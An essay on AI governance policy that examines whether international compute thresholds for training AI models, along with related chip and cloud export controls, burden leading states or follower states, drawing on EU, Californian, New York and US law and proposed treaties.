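# Whether compute thresholds make equal AI rules fall mainly on the leading states

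## What a compute threshold is and how an equal rule can burden states unequally

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule on AI models applies. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to report or test it or, in the strictest proposals, is forbidden to train it. The European Union, California and New York have put such thresholds into law. No international agreement contains one yet, although several treaty proposals do.

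Critics have long complained that arms control spares powerful states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire them. An international compute threshold could have the same wording for every state and still bind only the few whose developers train the largest models. Those are currently the United States and China, which is some months behind. The burden would seem to fall on the powerful states in this case. Whether that answers the complaint depends on how a threshold works and what equal treatment means.

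### Counting the computation

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. These operations adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, so that it gradually gets better at predicting its training data. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

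An outsider can estimate the total without seeing inside the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips actually reach. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If they ran at 40 per cent utilisation for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds, the total is 16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6 million, roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The 40 per cent and the 70 days are assumptions, but a second method gives a similar total. It multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (fragments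 of words) in the training data, which gives 6 × 405 billion × about 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method requires details of the model's design and data that developers guard. A data-centre owner can supply much of what an inspector needs for the first method, which is partly why Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. When analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, which matters only when a model's compute is close to a threshold.

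There is a less technical disagreement about which operations to count. Most of the computation goes into pre-training, the long first run on a large amount of data. Developers then refine the model with further, smaller rounds of training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, because refinement usually added about 1 per cent to the total when they wrote, and because later developers repeat it many times on the same model, so a regulator would have to keep re-measuring. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Erben and colleagues put refinement's share at about 20 per cent, a shift they admit they would probably not have foreseen a year earlier. European and Californian law count refinement too. If states agreed on a threshold but not on which operations count towards it, a good part of their agreement would remain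 unsettled.

### Why lawmakers count operations

The case for using training compute as a threshold rests on scaling laws. As training compute increases, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way, and its practical abilities tend to grow, though less predictably. More capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong goals. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, which is a practical advantage over testing a finished model. Reducing compute to stay below the threshold generally produces a weaker model, which discourages evasion.

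Heim and Koessler add a further advantage: training compute tracks cost, so a threshold puts the regulatory burden on the best-resourced companies and leaves small ones alone. The claim that an equal threshold would fall mainly on the leading states extends this reasoning from companies to countries. That extension needs its own argument, because states depend on one another's chips and models in ways that may not concern a small company outside the scope of a domestic law.

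Even so, compute is not a good measure of danger. Some large models pose little risk, some small ones pose a lot, and as algorithms become more efficient, the same amount of computation can produce a more capable model. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. They would use it to identify models for closer examination, then decide what the developer must do based on that examination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

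### Triggers, caps and clusters

A compute threshold can be a trigger or a cap. A trigger works as a filter, and developers whose models exceed it take on duties such as reporting. A cap forbids training above the threshold. Every compute threshold now in law is a trigger. A trigger requires the developer to do paperwork and testing and give up some secrecy, while a cap stops it from building the model at all. Compute is a crude measure of risk, which matters more under a cap. If a harmless model exceeds a trigger, an evaluation can show that it is harmless, but a model that would exceed a cap is never trained, so it can't be evaluated.

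Lawmakers can attach either kind to a training run or to a cluster, meaning a connected set of chips. A run threshold is an amount of computation, in FLOP, while a cluster threshold is a capacity, in FLOP/s or number of chips. A cluster can exceed its threshold without ever being used for a run that exceeds the other. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size that Elon Musk's company xAI was the first to reach, in July 2024, would need about a month at 40 per cent utilisation to perform 10^26 operations. But the same cluster might never train a large model and be used only to answer users' questions. As Heim and Koessler point out, a cluster rule applies to merely possessing the machines. A country that hosts big data centres for foreign customers and trains nothing itself could thus escape a threshold on runs but fall under one on clusters.

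### The thresholds now in law

The EU has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Amendments in 2026 changed other parts of the Act but not the threshold, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

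The Commission can depart from this presumption in either direction. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model that never reached the threshold. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

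The Act covers any company that places models on the EU market, including those established outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The most capable models come from American and Chinese developers, so the law falls largely on companies from those two countries, even though it mentions neither.

California's threshold is ten times higher than the European one. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25, is well over the European threshold and well under the Californian one. California's duties mostly concern disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists published governance frameworks,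 transparency reports, reporting of critical safety incidents and whistleblower protection. The heavier duties, such as updating the framework every year, apply only to "large frontier developers".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure of 10^26. The bill combined this compute threshold with a dollar threshold, according to MultiState's comparison of the two states' proposals, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The current version will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Revenue is a sensible second filter for companies, but a treaty that also had to cover government laboratories could hardly use it and would have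 to rely more on compute.

US federal law has no such threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first one anywhere, requiring developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

### Four ways to treat states unequally

Suppose a weak bridge is closed to all vehicles over 7.5 tonnes. The limit is the same for everyone, but it doesn't affect cyclists, while hauliers have to take a long detour. Most hauliers would grumble and accept it, because heavy lorries are what endanger the bridge. Even with the same limit for everyone, there would be three new grounds for complaint if the village shop on the far side had to pay more for its deliveries, the police let the local quarry's lorries cross, and the quarry's owner chaired the committee that can lower the limit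 to two tonnes.

States can object that a treaty treats them unequally in its wording, in the burden it places on them, in its enforcement, or in who controls its terms. Unequal treatment becomes a double standard when there is no reason for it that the disadvantaged states could accept.

Equal wording is the easiest kind of equality to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes with different duties. A treaty would have no such classes if it attached the same duties to any training run above 10^26 FLOP, wherever it took place.

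The direct burden of a compute threshold falls on the states where large training runs happen. At 40 per cent utilisation over 90 days, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100 chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200. But the rule can also burden states that never come near breaking it. The leading states might enforce the threshold through access controls, meaning limits on who may buy advanced chips, rent computing power or obtain advanced models. The follower states, meaning all the others, would then be burdened even though none of their developers had approached the threshold. European law already allows something similar on a small scale. When the Commission restricts access to a model, the developer loses a market and Europeans lose the use of the model.

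Even when a rule gives states equal duties, some can be better able to enforce it than others. Erben and colleagues suggest finding undeclared training runs through identity checks on cloud customers, registers of large clusters and protected channels for whistleblowers, and they expect most such methods to need international coordination. American chip and cloud companies hold much of the relevant information, so Washington could learn a good deal about a run in a smaller country, which would have far less ability to learn about American runs. States also differ in their power to penalize foreign developers. The EU can threaten them because they want access to its market, but few other follower states have such leverage over an American or Chinese company.

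In the EU, the Commission controls the threshold and must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Foreign companies covered by the threshold have no vote on it, and neither do their governments. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 because they thought the lower figure would cover too many models that probably pose no systemic risk. By April 2026, EU governments were also pressing for an update, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to one.

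An international regime could also come under pressure to lower its threshold. According to the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. If an international body reasoned the same way and lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the number of chips needed to cross it in 90 days would fall from 32,000 to 3,200, and a rule that had bound two states might start to bind a dozen. Leaving the threshold unchanged would not keep weaker states out for ever, because, as Heim and Koessler warn, developers with fewer resources come into scope as computation gets cheaper. Whoever chooses the threshold can also set it just above their own largest model and just below a rival's, which singles out the rival state about as effectively as naming it.

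A compute threshold, then, is almost by definition worded equally for all states. The remaining disputes are over whether the burden would stay with the leading states, whether anyone could enforce the rule against them, and whether the follower states would have a say when the threshold changes.

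## The view that a rule binding the strongest answers the double-standard charge

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as fair to companies. Applied to states, their points add up to an argument that an international threshold would not be a double standard:

1. The rule is formally equal, which means that its wording is the same for every state and names none.
2. It applies to very large training runs because those runs create the danger.
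3. The states that carry the burden are therefore the ones whose developers cause the risk, and they can also best afford the precautions.
4. Any other state whose developers reach the same scale takes on the same duties.

If the argument works, the rule does not disadvantage the follower states, since they have no duties until someone trains at that scale on their territory. It does disadvantage the leading states, but on the principle that riskier activities warrant closer oversight, which they would find hard to reject. A government already relies on that principle if it inspects chemical plants more often than paint shops.

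Equal wording does little to answer the double-standard charge, because a rule worded the same for everyone can still burden some more than others. In 1894 the novelist Anatole France mocked the "majestic equality" of the law, which forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges but in practice burdens only the poor. A compute threshold instead burdens those who have the most, and that unequal burden still has to be justified by the link between compute and danger.

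The promise of equal duties later matters to states that hope to catch up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a country that builds a bomb does not become one of the five recognised nuclear powers. If a compute threshold only triggers duties, a newcomer that crosses it reports and tests as the leaders do, and keeps its model. The promise is weaker if the threshold is a cap. If the leading developers had already trained models above the cap and could keep them, the rule would preserve their lead, and a latecomer could fairly object. Negotiators could ban using such models, not just training them, but then the leading states would have to withdraw products that people already rely on.

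### Treating like cases alike

The argument rests on the principle, which goes back to Aristotle, that the law should treat like cases alike. Under EU law, a lawmaker may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations identically, without an objective justification. The hard part is deciding which differences count. A threshold treats two runs of 10^26 FLOP alike even if they take place in different countries. To treat a run of 10^26 FLOP differently from a run of 10^22, the lawmaker has to show that the difference in size is related to danger.

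Companies have tested this reasoning in court, over thresholds based on turnover and on numbers of users. Hungary taxed telecommunications and retail companies on their turnover, at rates that rose from one band to the next. In the years in dispute, every company that stayed within the zero-rate band was Hungarian-owned, while foreign-owned companies predominated in the higher bands and paid most of the tax. The Hungarian subsidiaries of Vodafone and Tesco challenged the taxes as discriminatory and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2020), in *The special taxes levied in Hungary on the turnover of telecommunications operators*, said that turnover is a neutral criterion and a relevant sign of ability to pay. Foreign-owned companies paid most because they had the highest turnover in those markets, which the court attributed more or less to chance. It added that every company,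 foreign or not, enjoyed the zero rate on the part of its turnover that fell in the lowest band. A compute threshold similarly exempts every developer's small models, including those of American developers.

Amazon challenged the threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in November 2025, according to *DSA* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. The judges found that distinguishing platforms by number of users was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, because a platform that large can expose many people to illegal content. eucrim's *GC* reports that the fashion retailer Zalando had lost a similar claim two months earlier and appealed.

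Amazon also argued that lawmakers had designed the regime for platforms whose business depends on advertising and spreading content, and that a marketplace was a different business. The court answered that marketplaces can also pose systemic risks. A state could likewise complain that a compute threshold treats different cases identically, for instance if its one very large model only forecast the weather. The court's answer would be less convincing for that model, which is a good reason to let developers rebut the presumption of danger, as European AI law does.

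These rulings support the argument only up to a point. The General Court gave the legislature broad discretion, so the 45 million figure could stand without being the best one. The cases also concern companies, which can't opt out of the law but can challenge it in court. A state can refuse to join a treaty, and if it does join, there may be no court to hear its complaint. Governments also don't have to accept the reasoning. When France taxed digital companies above certain revenue thresholds, the United States called the tax discriminatory because it applied mostly to non-French companies, and considered retaliatory tariffs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital-Revenue Taxes Face Easier Path With EU Court Rulings*.

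### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Treating like cases alike explains why an equal rule may burden states unequally. A principle from environmental diplomacy also gives a reason to put more of the burden on the leaders. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that they had "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the global environment. All states share the responsibility because the damage affects everyone, but developed countries bear more of it because they put more pressure on the environment and have more money and technology to deal with it.

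With training compute, contribution to the risk and capacity to reduce it mostly go together, because the chips that create the risk are expensive. By contrast, a poor country that runs on coal contributes a good deal to climate change but can afford to do little about it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. A developer that can pay for such a run can usually pay to have the model tested.

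A compute threshold has an advantage over the way governments applied the principle to climate. The 1992 climate convention lists developed countries that have heavier duties. China was not on that list, and it stayed off after becoming the world's largest emitter. A compute threshold needs no list, so it would cover Chinese developers as soon as they trained a large enough model.

The comparison with climate is weaker on blame. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and much of what rich countries emitted decades ago is still in the air. Training a model does no damage by itself and is only loosely linked to any later harm. The leading states would bear a burden to prevent harm that their models might do. That is still a respectable reason for the burden, since governments make nuclear operators pay for safety before any accident, but it doesn't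 give other states the kind of claim that low-lying islands can make against large emitters.

Advocates of differentiated responsibility also want poorer countries to have influence over AI governance, as well as lighter duties. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference (2025), an organisation based in Beijing, proposes to share responsibility according to each country's development level, technological capacity and governance foundation. Leading developers would answer for the risks of the most advanced models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them. The conference complains that developing countries now carry heavy compliance burdens with hardly any influence on decisions. It cites a United Nations count in which only seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all seven major initiatives on AI governance, and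 118 had taken part in none. A compute threshold would place the duties on the leading developers but would not give those 118 states a say in decisions.

### Whom the advocates want a threshold to catch

Heim and Koessler, who want a threshold to leave small developers alone, add that the stricter the duties are, the higher the threshold should be, so that it covers fewer developers. If the same holds for states, a cap should bind fewer of them than a duty to report. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent treaty proposals, found that they generally favour lower thresholds (10^21 to 10^25 FLOP) than domestic laws do, even though several would forbid training above a certain level altogether.

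Heim and Koessler are writing about companies, so extending their argument to states is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Under environmental law, states already have a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do no serious damage in other states, so it makes sense to hold a state to account for the developers it hosts. But a developer rich enough to bear the burden of regulation may have a host state that isn't. If a foreign company built a large cluster in a small country, that country's government might have to supervise one of the world's most advanced models with no official qualified to evaluate it.

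Over time, it also becomes harder for a threshold to keep up with the risk while sparing poorer developers. As algorithms improve, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep catching equally capable models, which brings in poorer developers. Raising it to spare them means accepting more risk to society, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Cheaper chips add to the difficulty. In the data Heim and Koessler cite, the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that rate a $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years. Those who defend an international threshold on grounds of both risk and capacity will eventually have to choose between them.

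Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours sparing developers behind the frontier. The threshold in domestic rules is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few of the most advanced systems. Belfield also proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to harmonise and monitor these rules. The agency could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. If trends continued, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP and a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100 chip), drawing five gigawatts of power. Hardly any company could pay for that, and neither could most states.

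A rising threshold would keep most follower states permanently exempt, which fits the argument from capacity but is a weaker fit for the argument from risk. A model that was at the frontier three years ago may still be dangerous, and the rising threshold would let a follower state train an equally capable one without any scrutiny.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty between states, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty, under which models above a compute threshold would be audited during development. If public AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that training paused. The treaty would ideally cover private and public developers and civilian and military models, and it would have to include the United States and China to be effective. Several rival proposals would let a joint international laboratory train above a threshold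 that binds everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption. Their position fits the claim that equal scale brings equal duties, because whoever ran an exempt laboratory would have a privilege that no other state could gain by catching up.

### What the argument leaves open

There is a good reason for the leading states to carry more of the burden, but that doesn't make every threshold fair. The lowest figure in the review by Scholefield and colleagues is 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 chip running at 40 per cent utilisation would pass in about a month. Belfield puts GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at twice that amount. A treaty with this threshold would have the same wording for everyone and would cover university departments all over the world.

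Scholefield and colleagues leave the compute threshold in their own treaty open and would have the safety institutes set and revise it. When they wrote, they counted safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official institute, although several Chinese institutions together did comparable work. Follower states without an institute would have to trust the states that have one not to lower the threshold far enough to cover them.

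A good reason for the rule doesn't guarantee that the leading states will comply, either. Under the conditional treaty, each state would be responsible for enforcing the rule on its own territory, so the United States would have to stop an American company's training run, and China a Chinese one, just when doing so might lose them their lead. Belfield thinks an international agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. In that case, the follower states inside the regime would have accepted a rule that did not bind one of the two leading states.

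The proposed regimes would also place some duties on follower states before they train at scale. Scholefield and colleagues would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities and report how much compute they use, and would have governments track chip sales through customs and financial records. These duties are light compared with auditing a frontier model, but they would reach a country that rents out computing power and has never trained a large model. Belfield would go further and make imports of advanced chips conditional on compliance, but concedes that critics may find this as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

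A defender of thresholds can reply that these are faults of particular regimes. A threshold does not require a figure as low as 10^21, control by a handful of institutes or conditions on chip imports. Negotiators could publish their reasons for the number, give follower states a vote before anyone lowers it, and let international inspectors into the largest data centres.

This is a fair answer to complaints about the number and who controls it, since a treaty's text can deal with both. It is less convincing about the duties of other states. A threshold is of little use if nobody can find hidden training runs, and several of the methods for finding them depend on records of chips and cloud services in countries that train no large models themselves. If no threshold can work without those methods, better drafting will not remove the burden on those countries, and that burden has to be counted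 among the drawbacks of having any threshold.

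## The view that the burden moves to follower states through limits on access

A threshold that places no duties on follower states could still burden them through access controls. On this view, they would then bear much of the burden of a rule aimed at the leaders.

### Chips, services, models and votes

Representatives of developing countries voiced part of this worry at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reported warnings that AI rules could stifle early progress in emerging markets and that fragmented rules could concentrate advanced computing in rich economies. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to take part in the global AI economy. Xue Lan, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua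 University, wanted international organisations to make national rules fit together better. The setting matters a little because the Chinese government was using the conference to offer developing countries training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global rules.

Enkhbayar was talking about governance in general, and a high threshold already meets part of his request. Under a trigger of 10^26 FLOP, Mongolian developers could train models at 10^24 for years without filing any paperwork. His wish to take part in the AI economy is harder to satisfy, because an exemption from duties doesn't give anyone chips. The UN General Assembly had addressed the same wish in July 2024, when it adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

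A government that complains about access may have any of several problems that need different remedies. One is being unable to buy advanced chips. A compute threshold applies only to large training runs, but a limit on chip sales also affects a hospital group that wants to run a small model to read X-rays.

A government may instead worry about computing services, meaning processing power rented in someone else's data centre. Renting suits a start-up that can't afford its own machines. It also suits the countries that own the data centres, which lose income if another state decides who their customers may be.

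Even a country with plenty of computing power may lack advanced models. Developers of closed models keep the weights (a trained model's parameters) on their own servers, so foreign users depend on permission from the developer and the developer's government.

Finally, a state may complain that it has no vote on the rule. Better access wouldn't settle this, because whoever controls the rule could still tighten it later. A UN count relevant to this complaint found that 118 states had taken part in none of the major initiatives on AI governance.

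*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that at the September 2026 summit in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, Xi Jinping proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies. The network would mainly address those economies' lack of models. The same weekend, President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models, saying that America had to stay ahead of China.

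Once a user has downloaded an open-source model, no foreign government can easily switch it off. But running it still takes chips, and Chinese companies are short of chips themselves. According to reports cited in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026), DeepSeek cut off long conversations and set daily limits for non-paying users in November 2026 to save computing power. A network led by China also might not give its members much say in its decisions. When Xi spoke for developing countries, he was leading a state that a compute threshold would bind.

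### Models that already exist

A cap that leaves finished models alone preserves the leaders' advantage even if everyone may buy as many chips as they like.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap that would work this way. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above that line, and developers have trained more since. Owners could keep using these models but could train them further only up to 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody could turn an old model into a much stronger one. An international body would test new models trained within the limits, but a member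 state would get access to a model it had not trained only if the owner agreed.

Scher and colleagues leave the old models in use partly because many developers have published their weights, and nobody can recall all the copies. The published weights also weaken the complaint. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 40 times the capped amount of compute to train. A developer in a follower state could keep a copy and use the permitted 10^23 FLOP to adapt it. At six operations per parameter per token, this allows about 41 billion tokens of extra training text, which is plenty for adapting a model to a national language or legal system. But American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run, as they would any run above 10^22 FLOP.

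A company can stop running a closed model on its own servers, so the difficulty of recalling copies is no reason to leave closed models in use. Scher and colleagues would leave them in use because people benefit from existing AI and because, in August 2025, it did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. A follower state could reasonably ask why, in that case, it may not train a model of the same size.

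There is a decent reason to restrict new training runs while allowing old models. Developers have already seen what an old model can do, whereas a new run with better methods could get more capability out of the same compute, and nobody can reliably predict how much. A state without a frontier model could accept this as a reason for not training one. But it doesn't justify letting the owners of old models decide alone who may use them. A treaty could require owners to sell access to every member on equal terms. This would add some risk of misuse but require no new training runs.

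Normally the owners' advantage would wear off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, new models just under the cap would match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, after a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. But the draft also bans research that makes training more efficient, because it would eventually defeat the cap. If the ban worked, the old models would stay ahead for as long as the treaty lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

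### The chance to catch up

A cap stops a leading state from growing further. A follower state has less to lose today, but it may give up the chance to ever catch up, depending on where negotiators set the cap.

If a leader's largest model used 10^26 FLOP, a follower's used 10^24, and both multiply their training compute by four each year, the follower is about 3.3 years behind, because 4^3.3 is about 100. After another 3.3 years, the leader's largest model would use about 10^28 FLOP and the follower's about 10^26.

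| Cap on new training | Leader's largest model | Follower's largest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^24 FLOP, with old models still in use | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |

A cap at the leader's present level helps the follower, which closes the gap while the leader stands still, though the follower gives up the chance to overtake. A cap at 10^24 keeps the leader a hundred times ahead. Without a cap, the leader would also stay a hundred times ahead if both grew at the same rate, so the cap hurts the follower's relative position only if the follower would have grown faster. In absolute terms, the follower loses the 10^26 model it would otherwise have built.

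Most countries were never likely to grow faster than the United States. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a training run of 10^28 FLOP would cost about $7 billion. Cheaper chips would reduce that, but few follower states could pay even a fraction of it for one model. Still, a government that signs a treaty for several decades has to consider what its country might become. South Korea, for example, was poor in 1960, but its companies now make much of the world's advanced memory for AI chips.

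The research ban also matters more to a country that is behind. A state with good engineers and few chips would hope to catch up through better training methods or chip designs, and the MIRI draft restricts research on both. The restriction applies to American and Chinese researchers too, but their countries would keep the models they already had.

Scher and colleagues can reply that the follower states gain as much as anyone. If superintelligence threatens everyone's survival, a country does not benefit from catching up with the countries closest to building it, and a treaty protects Mongolia as much as the United States. This is a strong argument for joining even an unfair treaty, but it doesn't show that the treaty is fair, since negotiators could keep the same protection while also guaranteeing access to old models or setting a fixed date for reconsidering the cap.

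### The AI Diffusion Framework

No state has signed a treaty like this, but follower states have faced access controls, mainly American ones. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has been extending its restrictions on advanced chips since October 2022. Its main aim is to keep Chinese companies from obtaining the computing power for frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

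The broadest attempt came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. Chip exports to any country would need a licence, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explained, but exceptions made this a formality for some countries, while it remained a serious obstacle for others.

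The framework sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country was in a middle tier, with a default allowance of about 50,000 H100s over three years, which data-centre operators could exceed if Washington approved them. This tier included Poland and Portugal, although both belong to NATO and the EU. A treaty that sorted states this way would set different rules for different states in its text.

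The allowance would still have let a country in the middle tier do a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, if it had gathered most of its chips in one place. But the country could hardly have kept up as the leaders' runs grew, or trained such a model while also serving many users.

The US framework required a company to get a licence before sending a closed model's weights abroad if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It made exceptions for the closest allies and exempted models with published weights. The American developer would have had to apply for the licence, but a data centre in Poland could not have hosted the model if the US government refused. California's law uses the same threshold but places duties only on the developer. The same threshold can therefore burden either a leading state or a follower state, depending on which rule applies to models above it.

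Most companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. American companies and governments of partner countries had protested. BIS formally rescinded most of the framework, including the control on weights, only in November 2026. Because the framework was not enforced, the country allowances show what one administration was prepared to do but provide hardly any evidence of how follower states would have coped.

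In between, the controls on China stayed in force but changed. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain chips to China and Macau would be refused with case-by-case review. That May, BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that exporters still needed licences for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

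### The American rule of November 2026

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers computing services. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore use them in a data centre abroad, as Wiley Rein, another law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

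A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers that contain them, anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule does not cover high-bandwidth memory. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later wants to rent a large share of them to a Chinese company.

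Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, whether in a single data centre or in several that operate as one. Data centres that were already serving such customers above this limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule.

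At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The control therefore applies to far less computing power than a frontier training run needs. The limit is this low because a company could spread its work over several unconnected data centres. But it also affects a Chinese company that rents chips only to answer its customers' questions, and the Malaysian or Brazilian company that would have rented out the chips.

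The rule also restricts who may buy the chips. It restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries that American regulations single out on grounds of security, missile technology or arms embargoes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS justified the addition by citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to others.

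Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the new requirement in these five countries, although their suppliers must report the sales. If two identical data centres in Malaysia had different owners, one Malaysian and one American, only the Malaysian company's supplier would need a licence from Washington. American courts can reach an American owner more easily, which partly justifies the difference. But a Malaysian company with a spotless record has no way to get the same treatment, so Malaysia would have good grounds for calling this a double standard.

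Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes a further problem for Southeast Asian governments, which have to decide whose technology to build on while preventing the illegal resale of restricted chips. Their customs officers would be helping to enforce another state's policy, on which their governments had no vote. Brazil and Indonesia, both BRICS members, now have one more reason to consider the network that Xi offered in New Delhi.

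The rule is only a few weeks old, and it requires licences rather than imposing a ban. Its effect on these countries will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how long it takes. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

### Controls without a treaty

These American measures illustrate the follower states' complaint, but they are poor evidence that a compute threshold causes access controls. The United States adopted and changed them on its own, without a treaty or an international threshold. Its reasons have as much to do with military and economic rivalry as with dangerous models. In less than two years, it planned allowances for most of the world, dropped them, made it easier to sell certain chips to China and then restricted what data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies.

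To blame a threshold, critics would have to show that follower states would have less access with one than without it, but these states might have more. The MIRI draft, for instance, presumes approval for chip sales between members, though not to non-parties, which could suit a Malaysian buyer better than the present American rule. The United States might also relax its controls if inspectors could check what Chinese companies were training, but it might not, because it would still have military and commercial reasons to restrict those companies.

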